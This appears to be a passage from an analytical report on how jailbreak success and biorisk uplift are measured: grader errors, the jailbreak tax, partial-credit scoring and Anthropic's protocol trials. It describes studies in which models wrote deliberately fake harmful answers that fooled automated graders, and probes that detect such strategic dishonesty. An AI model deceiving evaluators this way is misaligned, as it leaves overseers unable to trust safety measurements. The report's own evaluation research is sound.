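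## Do graders mistake plausible answers for working ones?

Researchers seldom learn what an attacker did with a model's answer, so they usually judge how dangerous a model is by grading its answers. A typical study sends a model a few hundred harmful requests, often with a jailbreak, and reports the percentage of attempts that a grader marks as successful (the attack success rate). Graders look for different things, and nobody carries out the instructions to check whether they work.

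### What graders look for

The simplest graders only check for refusals. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) reports that early studies counted an answer as a success unless it began with one of a fixed list of refusal phrases. This check takes almost no compute, but nonsense passes if it doesn't open with a listed phrase. This kind of grader would have counted Ruth's spider-plant method as a success if she had needed a jailbreak to get it.

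Many later studies use a language model to judge, from the request and the answer, whether the answer is harmful. Such a judge can recognise an unusually worded refusal, but it can detect a technical error only if it has enough knowledge of the subject and checks for errors. *How Real is Your Jailbreak?* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts answers into refusals, irrelevant answers, unhelpful answers, incorrect answers and successes. It reports that a widely used method based on GPT-4 overestimated the attack success rate by an average of 27% compared with human judgement.

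Convincing errors explain only part of this excess, because some of the answers were off topic or too vague to act on. An attack success rate can therefore be much too high even if hardly any of the answers would set an attacker back.

StrongREJECT, a popular grader, uses a rubric to filter out empty answers. A refusal scores zero. A language model rates any other answer for how specific and convincing it is, and the program combines the ratings into a score between zero and one. This deals with vagueness, but an answer that only seems plausible can also be specific and convincing. A bread recipe with an exact but wrong oven temperature would get more points for being specific than one that says to use a hot oven.

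Mei, Liu and colleagues (2024) warned early on, in *"Not Aligned" is Not "Malicious"*, that many supposed jailbreaks were hallucinations. They proposed running code in an isolated environment and comparing answers about chemistry and biology with reference answers written by human experts. Running the code tests whether it works, but the comparison is only as good as the reference answers.

Researchers usually defend a grader by showing that it agrees with people. Mu compared six graders on two sets of answers that people had labelled. JADES, which splits a request into smaller questions and scores the answer to each, did best. It agreed with the labels on 92.3% of one set and 95.2% of the other, compared with 89.5% and 93.0% for StrongREJECT.

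A grader can score high on agreement and still miss every plausible error. Suppose a set contains 60 refusals, 30 working answers and 10 convincing wrong ones. A grader that judges the refusals and working answers correctly but accepts all ten wrong ones is still right 90% of the time. If the people who labelled the set also accepted those ten, the grader agrees with them on every item.

The results also depend on which language model does the judging. *JailMeter* (2026) reports that StrongREJECT found only 25.7% of the successful answers in one of the two sets that Mu used, while Mu's figures for the same set imply that StrongREJECT found at least 74%. The rubric was the same, so the difference most likely comes from the judge model. Another grader, JailbreakRadar, found 98.6% of the successful answers in the *JailMeter* test, but only 29.1% of the answers it marked as successful were, because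 it tended to accept any reply that sounded willing.

Graders can also miss harmful answers. In *The Missing Compliance Class* (Bin Safi, 2026), eight language models sorted the same 900 answers into refusals, evasions, compliance and gibberish. The share they labelled as compliance ranged from 1.0% to 24.8%. On another 900 answers, one small model labelled none as compliance, yet it agreed with the study's reference judge 78% of the time because most of the answers were plain refusals. Small judges often labelled harmful answers as evasions when they were written as fiction or history. A study that uses a small model as its grader may therefore understate the danger, even if every answer it counts as harmful gives wrong instructions.

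### Answers written to be wrong

To test whether graders notice errors, researchers need answers that they have good reason to think are wrong. They can get them from models that respond to harmful requests with deliberately fake answers, a behavior called strategic dishonesty. In *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs*, Panfilov, Kortukov and colleagues (2025) gave harmful requests to more than 80 models and told each one to sacrifice either honesty by writing a fake answer, helpfulness by refusing, or harmlessness by complying. The prompt gave an example of each option and told the model to reason about the choice, state it, and answer accordingly.

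Many models faked answers, but Panfilov and colleagues found no reliable link between faking and a model's general ability or whether it reasoned before answering. Grok 4 and Grok 3 mini tended to fake, Grok 3 did not, and GPT-5 almost never did.

This method is useful because the model states its intention, which it doesn't do in an ordinary conversation. However, the researchers had suggested faking to the models, so the results don't show how often models do it on their own. It does seem to happen sometimes, since Panfilov and colleagues cite tests by OpenAI and Anthropic in which a model appeared to comply with a jailbreak but gave a safe answer, which led to errors in automated grading.

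In *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models*, Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues (2026) tested six graders on 154 of the fake answers, each to a different request. One grader was their own method, SEAV, which splits an answer into steps, searches the web for evidence about each step, and works out which steps must come before others. A language model then scores whether someone could follow the procedure successfully. All six graders used the same Google model as the judge.

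Wu and colleagues also tested whether graders notice steps in the wrong order. They took 137 sets of instructions from the how-to website wikiHow and rearranged the steps of each in two ways, without changing their wording. One new order should still work. The other broke at least one dependency, like a recipe with the icing step before the baking step. A good grader should change its verdict only for the order that no longer works.

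| Grader | Fake answers marked as successes | Verdicts changed by a workable new order | Verdicts changed by a broken order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain model judge | 57.8% | 26.6% | 71.9% |
| Plain model judge with web search | 57.1% | 13.3% | 81.7% |
| StrongREJECT | 95.5% | 0.0% | 1.5% |
| JADES | 79.2% | 10.5% | 15.8% |
| JADES with fact-checking | 81.8% | 7.8% | 16.9% |
| SEAV | 42.2% | 9.6% | 61.0% |

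StrongREJECT accepted 147 of the 154 fakes. It also accepted 136 procedures in their original order, and changed its verdict on only two of them when the order was wrong. Web search barely changed how many fakes the plain judge accepted, and JADES accepted slightly more of them when it could check facts on Wikipedia. Wikipedia probably doesn't cover the small details that make a procedure fail.

The fakes were also unusually detailed. Wu and colleagues later used another language model to check whether answers contained enough specifics, such as quantities. It classified 85.7% of the fakes as specific enough, compared with 44.6% of answers that people had labelled in an earlier jailbreak study. The comparison is rough because different models wrote the two sets of answers, but a grader that rewards detail would tend to favour the fakes.

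Nobody independently checked that the 154 answers were wrong. A model trying to write a fake may give away something true, or leave enough correct steps for a competent reader to fix the rest. This uncertainty matters less for StrongREJECT than for SEAV. Even if half of the answers (77) would have worked, at least 70 of the 147 that StrongREJECT accepted would still be errors. SEAV accepted only 65, so all of those could be correct.

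The percentages also depend on choices Wu and colleagues made. They counted any StrongREJECT score above 0.25 as a success, which is a low threshold. When they used a different judge model for SEAV, the share of fakes it accepted fell from 42.2% to 18.2%. This drop is larger than the difference between SEAV and the plain judge in the table, so a better judge model may help at least as much as a better procedure.

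Wu and colleagues also tested the graders on 262 answers that people had labelled as successes or failures, because a grader could reject every fake by rejecting everything. SEAV agreed with 91.6% of the labels and StrongREJECT with 92.0%. SEAV wasn't simply stricter, since it correctly identified 97.4% of the successes, compared with 75.9% for the plain judge.

Taken together, the step-order figures also favour SEAV less than they first appear to. The plain judge with web search reacted more often than SEAV to a broken order and only slightly more often to a workable one. But the broken-order figures cover only procedures that the grader accepted at first, and the plain judge had accepted just 60 of the 137 originals, while SEAV had accepted 136. A language model also worked out which steps depended on which, so some of the orders counted as broken may have been workable.

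### Were earlier successes real?

Wu and colleagues then used SEAV to reassess answers that four public collections had labelled as successful jailbreaks. They looked only at answers with several steps in sequence. SEAV rejected 26 of 51 answers in one collection (51.0%), 17 of 49 in another (34.7%) and 15 of 68 in a third (22.1%). In the fourth, it accepted all 77.

Nobody settled which side was right in these disagreements. In the collection where SEAV rejected about half the answers, three people had independently labelled every one of them a success. Either all three repeatedly accepted answers that would not work, or SEAV rejected sound ones. People who label hundreds of answers may judge mainly by appearance, and SEAV may reject a correct step because a web search finds nothing to support it.

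If SEAV is right, the published success rates of some jailbreaks are roughly twice what they should be. Much of the excess would be wrong answers that look right, since Wu and colleagues report that most rejections were for false claims or faulty procedures. These are the answers most likely to waste an attacker's time. But the collections are small, and one had no rejections, so the problem is not universal.

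### Why the fakes pass

In another experiment, Panfilov and colleagues instructed the models to write answers that looked harmful but contained deliberate flaws. They removed the refusals and gave the rest to eight graders. More capable models wrote more convincing fakes, and all eight graders mistook Gemini 2.5 Pro's fakes for real harmful answers. StrongREJECT failed even with GPT-5-mini as its judge. Llama Guard, a classifier, did best, but Panfilov and colleagues say this is because it often misses harmful answers, whether fake or real.

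The graders failed because they could check only the text, which the models had written to look right. One fake included ingredients that don't exist. A chemist would notice this at once, and a grader that looked up every ingredient might too. A wrong quantity of a real ingredient is harder to catch, because that requires knowing the right quantity. Panfilov and colleagues suggest that current models may be better at writing harmful instructions than at finding their faults.

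Panfilov and colleagues detected fake answers using a model's activations, the long lists of numbers it computes as it generates text. They trained a simple statistical classifier, called a probe, on activations from when the model stated facts honestly or dishonestly, then applied it to the model's answers to harmful requests. In three models with about 32 billion parameters each, the probe flagged over 99% of the fake answers and fewer than 5% of answers to ordinary requests.

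This comparison alone is not convincing, because a probe that only detected harmful subjects would get a similar result. Panfilov and colleagues therefore used maths problems reworded to mention dangerous things. They told the models to answer harmful questions dishonestly, and looked at problems whose harmless versions the models could solve, so a wrong answer was probably deliberate. The probes still separated right answers from wrong ones in the larger models. They scored between 73 and 96 for the three largest models, but only 8 and 14 for the two smallest Qwen models, on a scale from 0 to 100 that penalises both missed lies and false alarms.

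GPT-5 did about as well as the probes when it was given a model's written reasoning along with its answer, averaging 47 across eight models compared with 49 for the probes. The reasoning often included an explicit plan to deceive. The graders in the main experiment saw only the final answer.

These methods can correct inflated scores only if the errors are deliberate. A probe for dishonesty can't detect an honest mistake about laboratory technique. Outsiders also can't read the activations of commercial models without the developer's help.

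### Can the jailbreak itself spoil the answer?

A jailbreak can surround a question with so much distracting text that the model answers it badly. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues call this loss the jailbreak tax. Their 2025 paper, *The Jailbreak Tax*, explains that it is hard to measure with real harmful requests. Judging an answer about weapons takes rare expertise, and without an unrestricted version of the model for comparison, nobody knows how good the answer would otherwise have been.

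They therefore used questions with known answers. They instructed or trained models to refuse maths problems or multiple-choice questions about biosecurity, and then used jailbreaks to get answers anyway. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they reworded maths problems to involve things like bombs, which triggered the model's own refusals without changing the sums. The tax is the fraction of accuracy that the model loses:

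(normal accuracy − accuracy after the jailbreak) ÷ normal accuracy

Accuracy after the jailbreak includes only the questions that the model answered, so refusals don't count as errors.

The largest loss of accuracy was 92%, in maths. After such a loss, a model that normally solves 94% of problems would solve fewer than 8%, although it might still explain its working in detail. Some other jailbreaks caused almost no loss. The loss for Claude 3.5 Haiku reached 26%. Jailbreaks with similar success rates could cause very different losses, so a grader that only checks for refusals would rate a jailbreak that ruins the answers as highly as one that leaves them intact.

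The harmless questions made these measurements possible, but they leave out much of what matters to an attacker. A maths problem has one answer and needs no practical skill. A model may also know less about weapons than about school maths, so its answers about weapons could be poor even without a jailbreak. The jailbreak tax compares a jailbroken model with the same model working normally, so it does not measure uplift. An attacker may still do better with a model that has lost much of its accuracy than with a search engine, and may do worse with a model that has lost none if its normal answers are unreliable.

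Newer models seem to lose less accuracy when jailbroken. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic tested 28 jailbreaks on five sets of science questions, mostly about biology. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average, while the much stronger Claude Opus 4.6 lost 7.7% when it could reason at length. Nikolić and colleagues found no such advantage for larger models, but they compared different sizes of the older Llama 3.1. Zhu and colleagues think the stronger models did better partly because they could decode questions that a jailbreak had disguised.

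In the earlier example with invented numbers, a user who noticed one error in ten needed advice that was right 73% of the time to break even. If a model is normally right 90% of the time, a loss of 33.1% lowers that to 60%, and the user is worse off than without the model. A loss of 7.7% lowers it to 83%, and the user still gains. So any protection the jailbreak tax offers against an attacker who can't spot errors is probably shrinking as models improve.

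The performance loss from jailbreaks may not have disappeared. Zhu and colleagues found larger losses on questions that needed more reasoning. In a preliminary test on a longer task that required the model to act on its own, some jailbreaks reduced the performance of a helpful-only version of Opus 4.6 by an average of 40%. For the main result, they tried ten ways of asking each set of questions and reported the best, which they could identify because they had the correct answers. An attacker has no answer key, so he may choose a worse way of asking. But he needs only one good jailbreak, and some reduced the strongest model's performance by almost nothing. All the models came from one company, and most of the evidence concerns multiple-choice questions.

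### When scientists read the answers

People can also misjudge, in either direction, whether a plausible answer is dangerous. In April 2026, The New York Times' *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* described more than a dozen conversations that scientists had shared with the newspaper. One scientist, the Stanford microbiologist David Relman, had tested a chatbot for an AI company and was so shaken by its answers that he went for a walk to clear his head. Another had received an 8,000-word protocol that was not entirely accurate but that the scientist thought could still have significantly helped someone with malicious intent.

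Anthropic, Google and OpenAI replied that the conversations did not contain enough detail to let someone cause harm. Alexandra Sanderford of Anthropic said there was an enormous difference between "producing plausible-sounding text" and giving someone what they would need to act. Google said its biologists had found that the information in some of the conversations was public and harmless.

The companies made two separate claims in their replies. An answer that lacks necessary details may not work, and an answer that repeats public information may work well but add little to what a search engine provides. Neither claim means that the answer would set an attacker back. Both sides also had interests at stake, as the companies were defending their products and The New York Times was suing OpenAI over copyright.

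Part of the disagreement was about who the attacker would be. Jens Kuhn, a bioweapons expert who read the conversations, thought some of the advice on logistics could help skilled biologists. Gustavo Palacios, a virologist at Mount Sinai in New York, doubted that an amateur could build a virus but was concerned about experienced people using AI. The same conversation could be useless to an amateur and valuable to an expert, so a single verdict on its danger would be misleading.

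Experts are better judges than most people, but an answer that frightens them may not be correct, and nobody had carried out the instructions. A fair test would give independent specialists a mix of real chatbot answers, reliable protocols rewritten in the same style, and copies of those protocols with a critical failure added, without telling them which was which. If they rated the faulty copies as highly as the reliable ones, their ratings of the chatbot's answers, whether alarming or reassuring, would be weak evidence of whether those answers work.

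Even a correct answer might not help anyone. To find out whether it does, researchers would have to run a trial like the one by Hong and colleagues, using a harmless task of similar difficulty. Results from the internet-only group would also test the claim that the information is easy to find anyway. Since the original conversations may be dangerous to publish, a government institute or another trusted body could hold them and report the results. For a computer attack, running the program on a practice network could settle much of the dispute more cheaply.

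### What a compliance score is good for

Researchers may have good reason to count a wrong answer as a successful jailbreak. If a developer trains a model to refuse requests for help with weapons and it answers one, the safeguard has failed even if the answer is wrong. Wu and colleagues accept this, and warn that SEAV may understate the risk from requests that a model should always refuse. The attacker may also ask again and get a better answer, and the same jailbreak may work on a later model that knows more.

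StrongREJECT's acceptance of 147 fakes seems more defensible for this purpose, because the models that wrote them had not openly refused. They had not really complied either, and whether developers should want such behaviour is a separate question. The mistake is to treat the number of willing answers as the number of dangerous ones.

Bin Safi recommends reporting how often a model complies alongside how often it fails to refuse, because the two can differ greatly. A third figure could show how many answers pass a check of whether they would work. Wu and colleagues estimate that SEAV costs about $200 per thousand answers, which most developers could afford, but it would first need better evidence that it is accurate.

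Suppose a model answers 200 of 1,000 harmful requests. Of those answers, 120 are vague, 50 are detailed but wrong, and 30 would work. One safeguard blocks 100 of the vague answers. This cuts the share of requests answered from 20% to 10%, but attackers can still get all 30 working answers. If a different safeguard blocked only those 30, attackers would get no working answers, even though the share would fall only to 17%.

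## Does a high partial score overstate danger?

Even if a grader makes no mistakes, a partial-credit score of 0.90 is easy to misread as a 90% chance that the whole procedure works.

### From correct steps to a working whole

If a procedure has 18 steps that all have to be right, and each step is right with probability p, regardless of the others, then the whole procedure is right with probability p¹⁸. That is 15% at 90% accuracy per step and 58% at 97%. At the same accuracy per step, a procedure with more steps is less likely to be entirely right.

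| Accuracy per step | 6 steps | 18 steps | 40 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 26% | 2% | 0.01% |
| 90% | 53% | 15% | 1% |
| 97% | 83% | 58% | 30% |
| 99% | 94% | 83% | 67% |

A score of 0.90 therefore makes a long procedure look much more reliable than it is. The score also understates further progress, since a rise from 0.90 to 0.97 almost quadruples the chance that an 18-step procedure works.

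These figures assume that errors in different steps are independent. Real errors often cluster, because a model that has misunderstood the task will get many steps wrong. If nine answers in ten were entirely right and the tenth entirely wrong, accuracy per step would average 90%, and 90% of the answers would work. If the same number of errors were spread evenly, every answer would contain one or two and none would work. Without the independence assumption, 90% accuracy per step is therefore compatible with any chance of success from zero to 90%. At 97% accuracy, the range is 46% to 97%.

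Some steps are also harder than others. Suppose a model always gets 16 of the steps right and has a one in ten chance on each of the other two. Its average accuracy is again 90%, but it gets all 18 steps right only 1% of the time. As long as errors are independent, uneven difficulty can only lower the chance of success, so a model with an average of 90% succeeds at most 15% of the time. This unevenness is probably common, since models make more mistakes on obscure details than on routine ones. In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, the model users were ahead at 21 of 22 steps but had one fewer success on the whole core sequence.

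### A protocol with eighteen gates

In April 2026, Anthropic reported a trial that measured both how much of a protocol was right and whether any flaw would make it fail. Biologists with PhDs but no background in weapons or defence had 16 hours to write a complete protocol for producing a virus. The virus is difficult to make, though the method is already public. Graders scored each protocol out of 96 points and checked it against 18 gates, which are requirements it had to meet to have any chance of working. Missing any gate counted as a critical failure.

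Some participants had only the internet, some had Claude Opus 4.6, and some had a helpful-only version of the newer Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic also had Mythos Preview write five protocols by itself, with extra software tools, and included an earlier trial of Claude Opus 4.5 for comparison.

Anthropic shows the internet-only group's results in a chart. *Claude Mythos Preview*, a page on an unofficial wiki, puts that group's average at 11.6 critical failures. *Section 2*, another unofficial summary, gives average shares of points from 0.27 for the internet-only group to 0.68 for the model working alone. These figures are approximate; the wiki's number for Opus 4.6 is 6.5, while Anthropic's is 6.6.

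| Who wrote the protocols | Protocols | Average critical failures, out of 18 |
|---|---|---|
| People with internet only | 6 | 11.6 (unofficial) |
| People with Opus 4.5 (earlier trial) | 10 | 5.6 |
| People with Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| People with Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Mythos Preview alone | 5 | 4.0 |

The Mythos Preview group did significantly better than the internet-only group, so the model helped people write better protocols. But nobody produced a complete one. The best protocols from the Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 groups each had two critical failures, and everyone else's had at least four. People with Opus 4.5 appear to have done better than people with its successor, but this may be because the groups were small and the Opus 4.5 group could spread its 16 hours over four days instead of three.

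In a November 2025 report, Anthropic gives an average partial score of 0.668 for people with Opus 4.5, which is 1.97 times the score of the internet-only group. But the Opus 4.5 group's protocols still averaged 5.8 critical failures (5.6 in the later report), any one of which would probably have ruined a protocol.

Anthropic has also changed what it counts as a worrying result. In November, an average below 4.5 critical failures would have been "an important signal of increasing model capabilities". In April, the threshold was 1.8. Mythos Preview averaged 4.3, which would have been worrying under the earlier threshold but was well above the later one. Anthropic had described the earlier threshold as highly conservative and said it might revise it. The change is reasonable if a protocol with four critical failures is useless, but some users could repair those failures.

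### Who can repair the failures?

The Mythos Preview group's protocols averaged 4.3 critical failures across 18 gates, so they passed about 76% of the gates. If failures are independent and the user repairs nothing, a protocol has less than a 1% chance of passing all 18. If the user finds and repairs nine failures in ten, the failure rate at each gate falls from about 24% to 2.4%, and the chance of passing all 18 rises to about 65%.

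| Share of failures the user repairs | Chance that no critical failure remains |
|---|---|
| None | 0.7% |
| Half | 10% |
| Three in four | 33% |
| Nine in ten | 65% |

The same score can therefore mean almost no danger or a great deal, depending on who has the protocol. Even 65% is only the chance that the written protocol has no critical failures. Anthropic warns that a large gap remains between having a perfect protocol and carrying it out, because the work is difficult even for experts.

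The failures in the trial may not have been independent. If they had been, about four of the 12 protocols from the Mythos Preview group should have had three or fewer failures, but at most two did. With so few protocols, this could easily be chance. It would also be expected if nearly everybody failed at the same few steps. In that case, whether a user could get a working protocol from the model would depend on whether they knew how to do those steps, not on how much else they knew, and their partial score would not predict this well.

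Some evidence suggests that the user matters this much. When Anthropic's red-team experts worked with Mythos Preview on their own scenarios, most reached plans that they judged to have only narrow gaps, although closing those gaps still took substantial outside expertise. In the November report, a specialist noticed that Opus 4.5 made fewer critical errors when an expert was questioning it. These tasks differed from those in the protocol trial, and the red-team experts were judging plans they had helped to write, so the contrast is only suggestive.

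A user who relies on the model to correct its errors may not get far. In Anthropic's June 2026 report on Claude Mythos 5, red-team reviewers found that the model's protocols stayed superficial until an expert refined them and that it recovered poorly when someone pointed out its errors. The reviewers said some of its occasional outright errors would be "catastrophic if unchecked".

An attacker can have a high chance of success after repairs even if the model provided little uplift. Someone who can repair nine critical failures in ten might have written a good protocol without the model. For a similar reason, when Anthropic interprets its red-team results, it relies mainly on experts' ratings of how much the model helped and less on how feasible their plans were, because these experts already have credible ways to cause catastrophic harm. The model mainly saves such people time. The chance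 of success probably rises most for someone who can recognise and fix most of the errors but could not have written the protocol alone.

### High marks on automated tests

Mythos Preview fell well short of the benchmark in the protocol trial, but it scored much higher on two automated tests, which Anthropic calls the long-form virology tasks. In these tests, a model works alone, with software tools, to design the entire complex process of acquiring a dangerous virus. Mythos Preview scored 0.81 on one task and 0.94 on the other, both above the 0.80 threshold that Anthropic considers notable.

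The tests and the trial are not directly comparable, because they cover different work with different rubrics, and most of the trial's protocols came from people using the model. But the five protocols that the model wrote by itself still had three to five critical failures each, so people were not the main reason for the poor results. A more likely explanation is that work scoring 0.81 or 0.94 can still contain several critical failures. Someone who saw only the automated scores could easily think that the model was close to producing working protocols.

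How Anthropic selects scores may also raise them. In November it reported the best of five attempts on one of the two tasks, and in April it reported the highest score among several versions of the model. Taking the best score makes sense for estimating the most a model can do, but an attacker may not know which answer is best.

Partial scores can also be too low. On the first task, Mythos 5 scored 0.77, below two earlier models, Mythos Preview (0.81) and Opus 4.7 (0.82). Anthropic attributed the drop to the model's answers, which were typically shorter than Opus 4.7's and often skipped small sub-steps that earn points. It did not think the model had become less capable. An expert would fill in those sub-steps from habit, but a novice might be stuck without them. The lower score therefore understates how useful the answers are to an expert, though it may be accurate for a novice.

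The scores have also stopped distinguishing between models. Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6, Mythos Preview, Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 all scored between 0.77 and 0.94 on both tasks, and the newest, Mythos 5.1, scored 0.81 and 0.87. Multiple-choice tests have the same problem. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* finds that on most publicly described multiple-choice tests of biological risk, models quickly approached perfect scores and clearly exceeded human experts. Small differences are hard to see near the top of the scale, which is where the chance that the instructions work as a whole changes fastest.

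### A test that can err in both directions

So far, each step has had an accurate grade. In its September 2026 report on Mythos 5.1, Anthropic says it is no longer confident that one of its tests grades steps accurately. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, built the test to find out whether a model can design pieces of DNA that would assemble into a virus and escape DNA manufacturers' screening of orders. Software grades designs for ten pathogens on five criteria, which cover whether a manufacturer could make the pieces, whether screening would miss them, and whether they would assemble as intended.

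All the models got full marks on two criteria, one for each of the first two concerns. They differed on the other three, which cover assembly. A model that met only the two easy criteria would earn 40% of the marks even though its designs could never function. Mythos 5.1 met all five criteria for one of the ten pathogens.

Even that result is uncertain. Anthropic writes that the grading may reject some valid approaches and pass designs that would not yield a working virus. It is increasingly concerned that the results don't meaningfully predict whether a design would work in biology, and it plans to drop the test from future reports.

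Grading mistakes can raise or lower the score. Suppose a grader wrongly rejects one working design in ten and wrongly passes one faulty design in ten. If 10% of a weak model's designs would work, the grader passes 18% of them (nine that work and nine that don't, out of every hundred). If 80% of a strong model's designs would work, it passes only 74%. The grader therefore overstates the weak model's success rate and understates the strong model's. It also makes the strong model look about four times as good as the weak one, when it is eight times as good.

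An attacker must get every step of a procedure right but needs only one pathogen, so the way Anthropic combines results across the ten pathogens raises a different problem. In June, a model would have reached Anthropic's higher level of concern by escaping every screening method for at least one pathogen. By September, it had to meet all five criteria for all ten pathogens on every method. If the grading were reliable, the September rule could miss a model that was dangerous with one pathogen and useless with the other nine. The rule is easier to justify if the grading is unreliable, because a single pass may just be the grader's mistake.

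### Why researchers give partial credit

Researchers could avoid inflated scores by giving a point only when every step is right, but such a score might not rise until it was too late to be a useful warning. If a model's accuracy per step rises from 50% to 70%, then 90% and then 97%, its chance of completing an 18-step procedure rises from about 0.0004% to 0.2%, then 15% and then 58%. A partial score would rise at every stage, but a researcher who ran 20 attempts at each would probably see no complete successes in the first two stages, about three in the third and about twelve in the fourth.

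The earlier versions of the protocol trial showed a similar pattern. In the November report, average scores were 0.403 for people with Claude Sonnet 3.7, 0.498 with Opus 4 and 0.668 with Opus 4.5, and critical failures fell from 9.57 to 8.36 and then to 5.8. (Some of this may be because the Opus 4.5 group had four days and the Opus 4 group had two.) A score that counted only protocols with no critical failures would almost certainly have been zero for all three models, hiding a large improvement. If failures were independent, the chance of a complete protocol would have risen from about one in 850,000 with Sonnet 3.7 to one in 1,100 with Opus 4.5, and then to one in 140 with Mythos Preview.

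Results on cyber tests have already made such a jump. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded on AISI's Zero Energy simulation, but two newer models succeeded in every completed run. When AISI tested Mythos Preview, it used both multi-stage simulated attacks and shorter puzzles, in which a model has to break into a system to find a hidden piece of text. A model can make measurable progress on the puzzles long before it can finish a whole attack.

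Partial credit also makes it easier to accept more than one approach. Anthropic used a continuous scale for some short computational biology tasks partly for this reason, and admitted that the scale complicated grading. By April 2026 it had stopped using the tasks because of new concerns about how they were specified and scored, although it said they had played only a very limited role.

### Sudden jumps and the choice of score

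The argument that pass-fail scores hide steady progress comes from a dispute about how models improve. In 2022, researchers noticed that some abilities seemed absent from small models and seemed to appear suddenly in larger ones, and they called these abilities emergent. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts how Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the choice of score might create the appearance of a sudden jump. If a model must get a long answer exactly right to earn any credit, its score stays near zero and then shoots up, even though the probability it assigns to each correct word, or piece of a word, may have been rising smoothly. The arithmetic is the same as for the 18 steps, with words in place of steps.

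Later work found that some jumps are real. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du and colleagues gave two large multiple-choice tests to models at many points during their training. They counted right answers and also used two continuous scores: the probability that the model gave to the correct option, and the Brier score. The Brier score adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the truth, so a confident wrong answer is penalized more than a hesitant one. All three scores stayed flat until the model was good enough at predicting text, then began to improve. A partial score would have given no earlier warning on these tests.

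*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) used a score that is even better suited to procedures that one error can ruin. The score depends only on the lowest probability the model gave to any piece of the answer it should have been certain of. It is continuous, but many good steps can't make up for one bad error. When the researchers trained the same kind of model repeatedly from different random starting points, the results still fell into two separate groups, one good and one bad. A smooth rise in the average could therefore come from more models having the ability, rather than from every model improving a little.

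But sudden jumps are not typical either. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes a reanalysis of 1,186 models on six tests and 4,569 models on six harder ones. None of the 12 tests showed the classic sharp transition. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) concludes that whether a jump is real depends on the task and on how the model learned.

Most of this work concerns short questions with known answers, so it applies only loosely to laboratory protocols. Even if Schaeffer and colleagues were right, they showed only that pass-fail scores can hide improvement, not that a model with a partial score of 0.70 is 70% of the way to being dangerous. For an attacker who can't repair anything, a protocol's usefulness may really jump when the last critical failure disappears, even if the model improved gradually.

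### Scoring by the weakest step

A researcher who wants to keep partial credit for each step can combine the scores in a way that reflects how the steps depend on one another. The simplest choices are to report the lowest step score (the minimum) or to multiply all the scores together (the product). Here are four invented 18-step answers, in which each step's score is its chance of being right.

| Answer | Average | Minimum | Product |
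|---|---|---|---|
| Every step has a 90% chance | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.15 |
| 17 steps are certain, one can't work | 0.94 | 0 | 0 |
| 17 steps are certain, one has a 50% chance | 0.97 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 12 steps are certain, six have a 50% chance each | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.02 |

The average ranks the answer that can't work above the one with a 15% chance. The minimum reflects the step that can't work, but gives the last two answers the same score although one is 32 times as likely to work as the other. The product scores all four answers correctly if errors are independent and each score is a probability. In practice, the scores usually aren't probabilities. A grader may give half marks for a quantity that is slightly wrong, when the true chance that the step works is 95% or zero.

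The product also depends on how finely the rubric divides the work. If its designer splits one step into two and gives each a 90% chance, the two together contribute 0.81 instead of 0.90, so the procedure looks less likely to work although the procedure itself hasn't changed. A rubric with hundreds of small items would make almost any answer look harmless.

Neither method is much use for judging what a skilled person could do with an answer. The answer with one hopeless step scores zero on both, but an expert who knows how to do that step needs to fix only that step.

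### Counting critical failures

Anthropic's gates avoid some of these problems. Graders don't have to assign a probability to every small item, because the gates cover only fatal errors. The number of failed gates also shows progress while every protocol still fails, which the product shows poorly and a pass-fail score can't show at all.

But the count gives every critical failure the same weight, whether a competent person could correct it at a glance or a specialist would need months of experiments to solve it. A protocol with one failure of the second kind could be further from working than a protocol with five of the first. Designers also base gates on the methods they have in mind, so a model that found a different workable method might still fail a gate, and an error that nobody anticipated would go unnoticed.

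Anthropic could make the count more informative, without revealing anything about the steps, by labeling the gates with random letters and publishing how many protocols failed each one. If three gates accounted for most of the failures, progress on those three would matter more than any change in the average.

Another check is to have experts judge the whole plan separately from its parts, as Gupta and colleagues did in their planning trial. They asked experts to estimate each stage's chance of success and the chance that the entire plan would lead to the weapon's delivery. Comparing the two can reveal careless optimism. If a plan has five stages and each has an 80% chance of success once the earlier ones have worked, the whole plan has a 33% chance. An expert who gives the whole plan 80% has either overlooked this or has a reason to think the stage estimates were too low. Both estimates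 are still opinions, because nobody has carried out the plan.

### Counting the hours of repair

Researchers could estimate how long a specialist would need to make an answer work, rather than score how much of it is right. This would separate slips from serious problems and give a figure in hours, which is closer to uplift than a percentage score.

Suppose a specialist would need 100 hours to write a protocol unaided. If he can check the model's version in 20 hours and repair it in another 10, the model saves him 70 hours. If the errors are well hidden, he might need 60 hours to check it and 60 to repair it, which is 20 hours more than writing it himself. Two answers with the same partial score could easily differ in this way. Checking takes time even where the answer is right, so a nearly correct plan may not help an expert.

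Researchers already ask for similar estimates. In an earlier run of Anthropic's crop exercise, expert graders guessed that the teams' strategies would have taken 40 to 95 working days, 72.5 on average, to produce without AI. With Mythos 5, teams of two people took 16 hours. But nobody produced the strategies without AI to check the estimate, and METR's first trial with software developers showed that experts can misjudge even whether AI is saving them time. Researchers could measure this better by giving some specialists the model's protocol to repair and asking others to write one from scratch, without telling either group what the researchers hoped to find.

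This would take many hours of scarce people's time. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, agrees with Anthropic's conclusion that the model probably can't replace the rare specialists needed to develop new weapons. But it objects that the conclusion depends too heavily on the subjective judgements of a few people, including just three on chemistry. It adds that expert grading may become impractical as models improve faster, and calls for new automated tests that target the real bottlenecks.

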